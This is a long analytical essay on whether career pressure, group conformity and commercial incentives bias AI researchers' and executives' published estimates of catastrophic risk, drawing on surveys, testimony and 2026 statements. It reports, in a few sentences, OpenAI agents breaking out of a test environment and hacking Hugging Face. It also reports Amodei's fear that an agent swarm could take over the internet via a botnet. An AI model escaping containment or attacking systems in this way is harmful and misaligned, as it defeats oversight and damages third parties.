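Many researchers who know most about advanced AI now work for companies, which can penalize them in ways a university department can't. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, insiders complained in 2024 that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to prevent such disclosures. It can still dismiss most of its staff at will, and those dismissed could lose lucrative payouts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who left OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he resigned partly so that he could "speak more freely" (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

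Insiders often fear penalties vaguer than dismissal. One insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for firms to publish their whistleblowing policies, expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using the official channels. AIWI, an initiative that supports AI whistleblowers, found that over twelve months far more insiders had raised concerns anonymously through journalists than under their own names. This is decent evidence that staff expect to be penalized for speaking up, but not that they understate the risk of catastrophe in particular, since the same fear would deter complaints about privacy or a badly run team. AIWI has also invited staff at six AI companies to take an anonymous survey about raising concerns and has promised a report, which may provide more evidence.

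The most specific accusation of self-censorship is about policy. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau argue that many people who joined AI companies to make AI safer privately think the race between the companies is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or disempowerment. They say many of these people would prefer a ban on AGI and should say so publicly. One obvious reason they don't is concern for their careers. Staff of large companies generally need permission to give interviews, and a researcher who tells every interviewer that the industry should shut down may lose that permission, and perhaps the attention of the executives they hope to influence. Some safety researchers openly say they choose their words carefully in public because they think they do more good inside the companies. Others say they don't favour a ban, or don't think one could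 work.

In *Against SURA* (2026), Scott Alexander argues against the position he abbreviates as SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), which holds that worried people should stop building AI at once and put everything into warning the public. He writes that from the beginning of the AI safety community until about 2023, most of its members thought a global pause had little chance and prepared for a world without one. That belief would have given them a reason not to campaign publicly, even without career pressure. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the years of closed-door discussion between researchers, executives and policymakers that accompanied this outlook.

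Both explanations are probably true of different people, and they affect readers differently. A safety researcher who privately wants a ban but publicly discusses only technical fixes makes the situation seem more manageable than they believe it is, even if every sentence is accurate. If the researcher never gives a probability, comparing published probabilities with outcomes cannot detect this understatement.

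### Pressure toward higher estimates

The pressures described so far all favour understatement, but they act on people whose colleagues or employers would rather not hear about catastrophe. The situation is different at an organisation founded to prevent AI catastrophe, where most staff took the job, and funders gave money, because they thought catastrophe was a real possibility. A researcher there who concludes that the risk is one in ten thousand has more or less concluded that the organisation should close. Colleagues will want very strong evidence for that, but will accept much weaker evidence that the danger is greater than they thought.

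Climate scientists' habit of asking for more proof from anyone who departs from the accepted view favours alarm in a group that is already worried about AI. Krueger's newcomer, who assumes that colleagues must have good reasons for their views, will come away from such a group with a high estimate of the risk. The wish to stay near the average view of one's colleagues, which Garnaut saw in scientists, would also pull any doubters' estimates upward.

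There is good evidence that concern about catastrophic AI risk is the norm in some groups. The 2025 survey of 111 experts asked whether catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers averaged above 3. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's median estimate of the chance of AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 40–60%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. The event's organisers attribute the difference partly to who chose to attend, and partly to different wording and the time between the surveys.

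But these figures may only show that worried people seek each other out. To show conformity, a study would have to record people's views before they join the community and again a few years later, and compare them with the views of similar people who never joined. There doesn't seem to be such a study.

The remaining evidence is testimony, and it conflicts. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, writes that AI is nowhere close to killing everyone, sees no realistic path to it for at least three years, and calls this point "severely underrated in my community". (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, and Decker promises that his views are independent of it.) Alexander complains that older members of the safety community now "heap scorn" on planning for a world without a pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Scott Alexander's Against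 SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, which includes a section arguing that building something that might kill everyone is evil. An AI company employee who reads that section has both a moral and a social reason to leave.

Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers, sees the reverse. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she writes that the "sophisticated and worldly position" around her is to worry about over-regulation, while she thinks that failing to stop dangerous AI would be vastly worse. Grace and Decker, writing eight days apart, both felt that the people around them leaned the wrong way. Their accounts may be compatible, because Decker is talking about probabilities and Grace about policy. A community could expect its members to give a high chance of catastrophe and also to sound moderate about what governments should do. That would also fit Bagiński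 and Buteau's complaint.

### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of a real risk that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development.

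Individuals went further in September. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but did not say it was fake. He said researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. The next day Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic, agreed with him and added that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board that week and published an estimate of a 15% chance of catastrophic loss of control within three years. Later in the month Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called his own estimate, at least a 10% chance of extinction,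 "ridiculously high".

One reading is that people had thought this for years and finally felt able to say it. Coxon's remarks to the BBC support it. According to SmarterArticles, Coxon said that people building the technology are "genuinely frightened" and that some colleagues have quietly made contingency plans, including looking at rural property. Nanda spoke in one of a set of video testimonials. Participants said that AI companies celebrate the people who build new models more than those who urge caution, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Another participant, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, said it was on him and the rest of the field "to be direct", which suggests he thinks the field hadn't been.

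The explanation is less convincing for Hubinger, at least as an account of his probability. Axios pointed out that prominent figures had given similar odds for years, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Researchers in the labs routinely discussed such numbers, though the public mostly hadn't noticed.

The July statement is poor evidence that researchers had become less restrained, because Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it, so their employees needed little courage to sign too. The text is also rather mild. It doesn't mention extinction or give a probability, whereas Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment beneath it that the world is "locked in a deadly race" and must coordinate to survive. Drafting by consensus may have toned the statement down, as Brysse and colleagues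 suspected of the IPCC. However, only 76 of the 1,171 signatories left comments, and they may have been the most worried ones.

For several people, the evidence favours a real change of belief. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, writes that "I now believe" there is a meaningful risk in the very near term, and cites AI's recent progress, the difficulty of alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) and recent incidents. He had little taboo to overcome, since he co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016 (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In September he put the risk at 4% over the next year, and by mid-November, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, his estimate had more than doubled. Part of the change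 could be wording, as the first figure was for loss of control and the second for an AI takeover, and Christiano had warned that his numbers weren't stable. But he had already published a frightening figure in September, so it's hard to see what pressure to stay quiet could have eased in between.

Dan Selsam, who works on AI capabilities at OpenAI, describes a change of mind that closely fits Krueger's history. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, he recalls that AI techniques had repeatedly looked mysterious and then turned into ordinary, harmless tools. He had expected the same of language models but no longer does. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, called the recent pace of progress a shock even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities. In July, OpenAI's AI agents gave them all a reason to reconsider by breaking out of a test environment and hacking the AI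 company Hugging Face.

The safety community may also reward alarm. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, and Mowshowitz's reply to Alexander argues in one section that quitting a major lab while raising the alarm obviously works. Nanda's fellow participants were also not a random sample of researchers. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control, collected the testimonials. A few months earlier, its founder, Jeffrey Ladish, had told a cheering audience that the field needed people to explain such findings to the public (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The people who speak out are also a minority. During an earlier wave of warnings in February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that most people at these companies remained confident that they could steer the technology without serious damage.

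Rewards for alarm don't make the warnings insincere. Coxon gave up his job and his industry, and an audience of millions would be poor compensation if he thinks he may have only a few years to live. But if these rewards make worried people more audible than their calmer colleagues, the average estimate of risk that the public hears will be too high, even if everyone reports their honest belief.

Hubinger put the risk of extinction at more than 10% within a decade. Nanda put it at 10% or more, Hinton has said 10–20%, and Christiano put the risk of a takeover at about 10% in a single year. A constant risk of 10% a year would add up to about 65% over ten years, so Hubinger and Christiano may be much further apart than they sound. According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty. If so, the researchers who settle on it will include some who would say 2% if pressed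 and others who would say 40%, and their similar figures are not repeated measurements of the same risk.

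## Commercial incentives to exaggerate or to reassure

The people who accused Hubinger of "fear marketing" were using a three-step argument that critics have made about AI companies since at least 2023.

1. AI companies attract investors, customers and staff by convincing them that their systems are, or soon will be, extremely capable.
2. Only an extremely capable system could cause a catastrophe, so a company that warns of one is also praising its product.
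3. A company therefore has a reason to issue such warnings whether or not they are true, and outsiders should give them little weight as evidence.

Few people would dispute that claims about AI's capabilities help sell it. Hendrix (2026), introducing a discussion among academics who study technology hype, remarked that the trillions of dollars going into AI both require hype and compound it. The law professor Ryan Calo argued in Undark in 2023 that warnings of danger help sell AI too. He wrote that "doomsaying is great marketing" after Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and other executives signed a one-sentence statement ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A business that reads about extinction may start to worry about being left behind, and a government may start to worry about China. Calo still thought most of the signatories were sincere.

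A company can boast about its AI without warning anybody about it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast", while suggesting that AI could be bigger than the industrial revolution. In late November 2026 Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. The next day, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked Congress for a legal limit on how fast AI may improve AI, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Both companies were advertising AI that can improve AI, but only Anthropic called it dangerous.

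A company has a commercial reason to warn about AI risk rather than simply boast only if the warning brings it something that a boast doesn't. A warning might make the company's boasts more believable, because people tend to trust an admission. It might help with hiring. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes choose it for the same reason. A warning might also bring regulation that hurts competitors.

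How far to discount a warning depends on how likely the company would be to issue it if there were no danger. Suppose a company would warn with 90% probability if the danger were real and 80% if it weren't. The Bayes factor is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so an outsider who started at a 10% chance of danger should move to 11%. If a false warning would hurt the company so much that it would issue one only 9% of the time, the Bayes factor would be 10 and the outsider should move to 53%. The estimate shouldn't fall below 10% in either case, so the hype argument can make a warning worthless as evidence but can't turn it into evidence of safety. Calo's own belief that the risk was low rested instead on his view that there was no obvious path from the models of 2023 to an AI that could form a hostile intent or get around every effort to contain it. That view has become harder to defend since OpenAI's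 agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026.

### Criti-hype, distraction and regulatory capture

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a company's boasts at face value and presents them as frightening. He mainly had academics and journalists in mind, but a Vice podcast later applied the idea to Big Tech's talk of AI doom. The idea fits companies less well, because a company that warns about its own product may know things that outsiders don't, whereas a critic who repeats a boast without checking it has been careless. The charge of criti-hype also holds only if the boast is false, which we can now check for AI.

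A 2023 *Nature* editorial charged that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and *Big bang, low bar* sets out to answer that charge. Calo suggests a commercial motive for such talk. Companies would have to spend real money to fix biased systems, limit surveillance or make up for lost jobs, but he expected that to "mitigate the risk of extinction" they would only have to pay for vague white papers, workshops and some donations.

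Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the public is distracted in this way. In three experiments in 2024, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain either headlines about AI catastrophe, AI's immediate harms or AI's benefits, or no headlines. The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one experiment people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but a larger experiment afterward found no such drop. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about extinction, whatever they had read.

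This survey of the public is good evidence against one version of the charge, but it provides little evidence about Calo's complaint, which was about what companies spend and what lawmakers attend to. Lawmakers with limited time might still choose the wrong AI bill to work on.

In October 2023, according to Business Insider, Andrew Ng, who taught Altman at Stanford, told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Regulation prompted by such fear could favor large companies. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) points out that complying with regulation involves large fixed costs. An audit costing $20 million a year would take 0.04% of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion and 20% from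 one that earns $100 million. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that AI has features that make regulatory capture (an industry bending regulation to its own ends) more likely, including rapid change and officials who know less than the companies do.

However, lawmakers can exempt small companies, and the lobbying record doesn't fit Ng's version well. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* also reports that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to regulate the businesses that build products on large AI models rather than the makers of the models. These companies wanted to escape the rules, so it would have helped them if officials had thought the models harmless.

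### Reasons to play the danger down

Companies have at least three commercial reasons to reassure people. A company that calls its product potentially lethal gives evidence to anyone who later sues it for negligence. Frightened lawmakers may pass laws that delay its products, and frightened voters may demand such laws.

Altman illustrates the second reason. In May 2023 he signed the extinction statement and also warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if regulation there became too burdensome. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. After winning amendments, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably exceeded its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

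Companies have also tried to control what their staff disclose. Besides the non-disclosure terms that insiders complained about, Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the demand after the report. In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research showing that AI might damage the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two researchers leaving. WIRED's report relies on anonymous accounts, and the research concerned jobs, not extinction. But if these accounts are right, OpenAI held back unfavourable findings about its product that, according to the hype argument, should have helped its business.

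Public alarm has become a serious problem for AI companies. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of Americans said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. President Trump, who rejects a slowdown, blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject. A chief executive who warns of catastrophe therefore risks annoying the president and adding to public demand for restrictions.

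Reassurance about AI can be as wrong as alarm. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, replied to the 2023 statement with *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism*, part of a series that defends the technology industry against its critics. In it, David Moschella wrote that machine intelligence surpassing humans generally "won't happen for a very long time, if ever", and called AI systems turning against people the stuff of science fiction. Three years later AI was solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because he sells AI should also discount reassurance from people with a stake in the industry.

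These incentives should lead a company to be alarming about AI in general and reassuring about the products it is currently selling. Altman fit that description in 2023, but Anthropic fits it less well in 2026, because Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had also had incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe.

### How company leaders' predictions turned out

If commercial incentives distort what company leaders say about AI's abilities, their predictions with specific dates should turn out too optimistic. They do, but people disagree about how much.

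Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public greatly underestimated progress, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Mostly only company leaders were too optimistic, and "only a little". Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders predicted would happen in six months happened in six to 18 months. He isn't a neutral judge, since critics had accused his own 2025 article on AGI of believing the chief executives' hype, but he marks several of his own forecasts as far too low.

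AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a web page that grades famous predictions, gives a much harsher verdict. As of its 4 September update, it had settled five forecasts and marked only one as a hit. The four misses included all three forecasts by leaders of AI companies: Amodei on AI writing 90% of code, Altman on AI agents joining the workforce, and Elon Musk on AI being smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one hit, a forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent much of his career warning about AI and doesn't run an AI company.

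Both assessments can be fair, because it is unclear whose code Amodei meant when he said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. If he meant everybody's code, the forecast failed in September 2025. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he now says that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies. If he meant those companies, he was right about the direction and his forecast was off by about a year, roughly the longest delay Todd's rule allows. "Most" could also mean 60%, though, and a prediction about code in general is much more exciting than one about a handful of firms.

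In January 2025, Altman predicted that during that year we "may see the first AI agents" join the workforce and materially change what companies produce. The words "may" and "first" make the part about joining the workforce almost impossible to get wrong, since one useful coding agent at one company would satisfy it. The part about what companies produce could prove false, and anyone who grades him mainly on that will probably mark him wrong.

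Musk's prediction is the clearest failure, and it also shows how generous Todd's rule could become. He made it in April 2024, about 20 months before his deadline. Tripling that time, as the rule does for a six-month forecast, would give him until 2029.

Wording caused a different problem with a forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, who worked part-time at Google but did not lead a company. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists and that it was obvious deep learning would outperform them within five years. The Ledger marked this as missed because the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Hinton was clearly wrong about training, but the number of radiologists doesn't measure whether machines read scans better than they do, which was his capability forecast.

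The tally is also biased toward bold predictions with short deadlines, which are scored first and mostly turn out wrong. A prediction about 2025 can already be proved wrong, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AGI was five to ten years away, a prediction that will stay unresolved for years. Even without this bias, five results would be too few to show much.

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the most striking of the successful forecasts. Todd names him as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

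I would expect an honest enthusiast to be early too, because people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take.

The leaders' small lean toward optimism is consistent with the hype argument but doesn't prove it. The lean is also too small to justify dismissing their predictions. Someone who believed them and added a year would have been far more accurate than someone who ignored them as advertising. This evidence covers only what AI can do, not how dangerous it is.

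### What a call to slow down costs

In September 2026 Amodei asked his own industry to slow down, which an ordinary salesman wouldn't do. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a badly behaved swarm of AI agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This claim is hard to score because he said only that it could happen, but it is much more specific than a probability of extinction.

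He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators that access.

At that point Amodei had given up very little by making the call. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Slowing everyone down also benefits whoever is in front, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought that this was Anthropic. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but says his proposals would all benefit Anthropic and that he "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would be much of a check, because if they earn a fifth as much as the company staff they sit beside,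 they will eventually apply for jobs at the company.

Anthropic took several commercially costly steps in November. Constantin reports that it postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next generation. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. More than 100 staff, including several senior people who had worked on making the models more capable, were moving to safety and security. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on improving later ones. Amodei pointed out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads by three months, a six-week delay would use up half of that lead.

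This goes further than the white papers and workshops that Calo predicted. It is also stronger evidence than the September essay, because a company that regarded the danger as a sales pitch would be unlikely to give up half its lead over it. The company may recover some of what it gives up. Recruits like responsible companies, as Amodei says, and an accident just before a share listing could cost far more than a delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it requires a near-term sacrifice and sometimes doesn't.

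The November essay also weakens the claim that Amodei only wants rules that favour his company. He asks for a federal law that would let states go further in most areas, and he wants companies that obey it to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite on both points. At most, though, this evidence shows that Amodei believes what he says, and he could still be overestimating the risk.

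### Do views follow interests?

The hype argument would be stronger if people's claims changed when their interests did. Altman's views on policy have changed a lot. In May 2023 he suggested to the US Senate that an agency should license the most powerful models. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". Karpf notes that in September 2026 both Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's call to slow down. Altman had much more to lose from licensing in 2025 than in 2023, so the first change fits his interests. The second is harder to interpret. A slowdown gives a company that is behind time to catch up and lets a company in front keep its place, so a cynic could find a motive for any answer Altman gave, and his answers can't be used to test that kind of theory.

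Comparing companies is a little more informative. In 2023 all of them would have gained from seeming capable, yet Altman and Amodei signed the extinction statement while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was dismissive, as he had been since at least 2016. Meta was giving its models away and had the most to lose from rules on open models, so Zuckerberg's view matched its interest in avoiding regulation. But Microsoft's chief technology officer signed the statement while its chief executive dismissed such worries, though they had the same shareholders.

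People who leave the industry offer the best test, since a warning made for commercial reasons should fade once the speaker no longer works for the company. Hinton became more outspoken after leaving Google, as did Coxon and Kokotajlo after leaving their companies. Yann LeCun, a leading sceptic about AI catastrophe, left Meta in late 2025 and remained a sceptic. Christiano moved into the industry by joining OpenAI's board, and his estimate of the risk went up. In these cases, people's views don't seem to have depended on their jobs.

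People who left AI companies and then warned about the risks are the famous cases, but someone who left and stopped worrying would have no reason to tell the press. A proper test would anonymously ask staff to estimate the risk, then ask them again two years after some of them had left. It would also record who had sold their shares, because people who leave an AI company often still own part of it.

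## Who gets counted as an expert on AI catastrophe

Hinton and LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the same technology. Hinton has put the risk of extinction from AI at 10–20%, while LeCun's figure for catastrophe is below 0.01%, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). An outsider can't use a degree or licence to decide which of them to believe. People who train AI models know how the models behave, but a catastrophe would also depend on how governments react, how well hackers' targets defend themselves and how hard it is to grow a virus in a laboratory. A forecaster with an excellent record on elections may know nothing about any of these subjects.

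An "expert estimate" of the risk reflects who gets counted as an expert, and that depends on four sets of choices. Survey organizers pick a field, such as machine learning, AI safety, economics or forecasting. The people in that field chose it, often years earlier and sometimes because of what they already believed about AI. Some of them choose to answer the survey and others don't. Finally, journalists decide whom to quote.

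### Which field to ask

The best-known figures on AI researchers' views come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a repeated survey of authors at leading AI conferences run by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to every author they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences or in one journal. They got 2,778 responses. To keep the survey short, they gave each person a random selection of the questions.

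"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports a survey of researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because at least a quarter of the answers were 19% or more, which raises the mean but not the median. A newspaper could honestly report either number as what AI researchers think.

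These researchers know the technology better than almost anyone, but Grace and colleagues point out that they have no special skill at forecasting. In the same survey, they expected AI to take 27 years to solve famous open problems in mathematics, and it took about three. AI Impacts summed up the answers of the 1,580 researchers in the 2024 round as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" in the subtitle of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

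A panel of AI risk specialists gave estimates that look far more alarming. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and then revise their own. On average, the panel put the probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and designing weapons.

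If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85%. The panel can't have meant quite that, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. But the definition of "catastrophic" matters more. It covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, like democracy. The botnet that Amodei feared in September 2026 could qualify without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. And people who agree to rate two dozen AI risks twice probably care about the subject more than most.

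Forecasters could also be counted as experts. As of March 2026, the mean forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction from any cause by 2100. *The Economics of p(doom)* attributes about 3 percentage points of that to AI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 experts and superforecasters made and debated forecasts. AI experts gave a median of about 3% for extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters, chosen for their record of accurate short-range predictions, gave about 0.4%.

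Economists may not ask the same question. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how large a chance of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth, not how likely extinction is.

| Who answered | What they were judging | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at AI conferences, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
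| Delphi panel, 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or similar, from dangerous capabilities by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | About 3% |
| Audience at a Harvard talk, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded | Median 40–60% |

Someone could consistently give 21.5% to the Delphi panel's outcome and 5% to ESPAI's, because the panel's is a much smaller disaster. So the gap between those two rows isn't evidence that the specialists were more pessimistic than the conference authors. The first and last rows make a better comparison, because the Harvard survey adapted its question from ESPAI's. Even allowing for the changes in wording, a median about ten times as high must owe a lot to who was surveyed.

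### People choose their field

About 180 people attended a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Of these, 89 answered a survey both before and after the talk. Beforehand, 93% of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same statement in a 2024 poll. Two years of AI progress may explain some of the difference, but few people attend such a talk unless the subject already worries or interests them.

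People's views on AI risk should affect their choice of career more than their choice to attend an evening event, because a career is a bigger commitment. Safety organisations attract people who are already worried, and somebody who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has a reason not to build it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Soares and Greg Kestin, who interviewed him at the event, suggest that career choice may bias AI researchers toward low estimates. If so, self-selection biases surveys of conference authors toward low estimates and surveys of safety researchers toward high ones, and no one knows which bias is larger.

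Severin Field's survey of 111 experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the groups also differ in what they know. Field asked people how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This safety concept is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. A third knew just as little about the alignment problem, the central topic of AI safety. The experts who knew least about the safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe, while the most concerned knew slightly less about the machine learning concepts.

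Field thinks that lack of exposure lowers concern. If so, many researchers are calm because they haven't met the arguments, and a survey of them will put the risk lower than they would if they had. But concern could also lead people to study the concepts. People who believe in astrology know its vocabulary better than astronomers do, but that isn't evidence for astrology. One concept Field asked about was coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea of what an AI should aim for. Someone who knows that term has probably spent time among people who worry about AI, so the question may partly measure which community a person belongs to.

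The Harvard event offers some support for Field. The 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimates by about 12 percentage points on average, and none lowered them, so exposure to the arguments can increase concern. But they had just heard a persuasive author make his case, and some may have felt that a higher answer was expected. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Before the event, people who knew the arguments well gave roughly the same estimates as those who didn't.

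ESPAI is more informative because it surveyed ordinary AI researchers rather than an audience for a book about AI catastrophe. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave somewhat higher probabilities of extinction than those who hadn't, but the median was 5% even among people who had thought about it only a little. This makes it hard to attribute most of the disagreement to ignorance. The larger contrast in Field's survey is probably due more to how he recruited participants. Only about ten of them were safety researchers, and most of those had taken part in one fellowship in Cambridge. People who apply for an AI safety fellowship tend to know the concepts and to be worried, whichever came first.

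### Who answers the survey

ESPAI's 2023 invitation reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 15% of the recipients took the survey. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If we round that to 40%, then out of every 100 people invited, 6 gave at least a 10% chance and 85 did not answer. The share of all invited researchers who would give at least a 10% chance could therefore be anywhere from 6%, if none of those 85 would, to 91%, if all of them would.

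Neither extreme is believable, so suppose instead that worried people are $r$ times as likely to answer as everyone else. If $s$ is the share of worried people among the respondents, their share among everyone invited is

$$p = \frac{s}{s + r(1-s)}$$

With $s = 0.4$ and $r = 1.5$, this gives about 31%. $r$ would be 1.5 if 19.5% of the worried people and 13% of the others answered, which is plausible. If worried people were three times as likely to answer, the true share would be 18%. The bias could also run the other way. If they were only two-thirds as likely to answer, perhaps because they were busy or fed up with the subject, the true share would be 50%.

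The median of 5% is sensitive to who chose to answer. On ESPAI's question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If researchers with that view were 1.4 times as likely to answer as the rest, fewer than half of all the researchers invited would have said 5% or more, and the median for the whole group would be below 5%.

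AI Impacts took precautions against this kind of bias and then looked for signs of it. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so most recipients had no way of knowing that the survey would ask about extinction. A trial with a $50 reward got many more responses than one without, so AI Impacts offered the money to everybody. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote, reports several checks:

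- About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Even if the few who dropped out or skipped the extinction questions were all the least worried people, the median would still be 5%.
- Only 10.3% of respondents described the social effects of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest of theirs. Since nearly all safety researchers would say this, they can't have made up much more than a tenth of the sample.
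- Researchers who had thought about those effects a little or very little gave the same median as the whole group.
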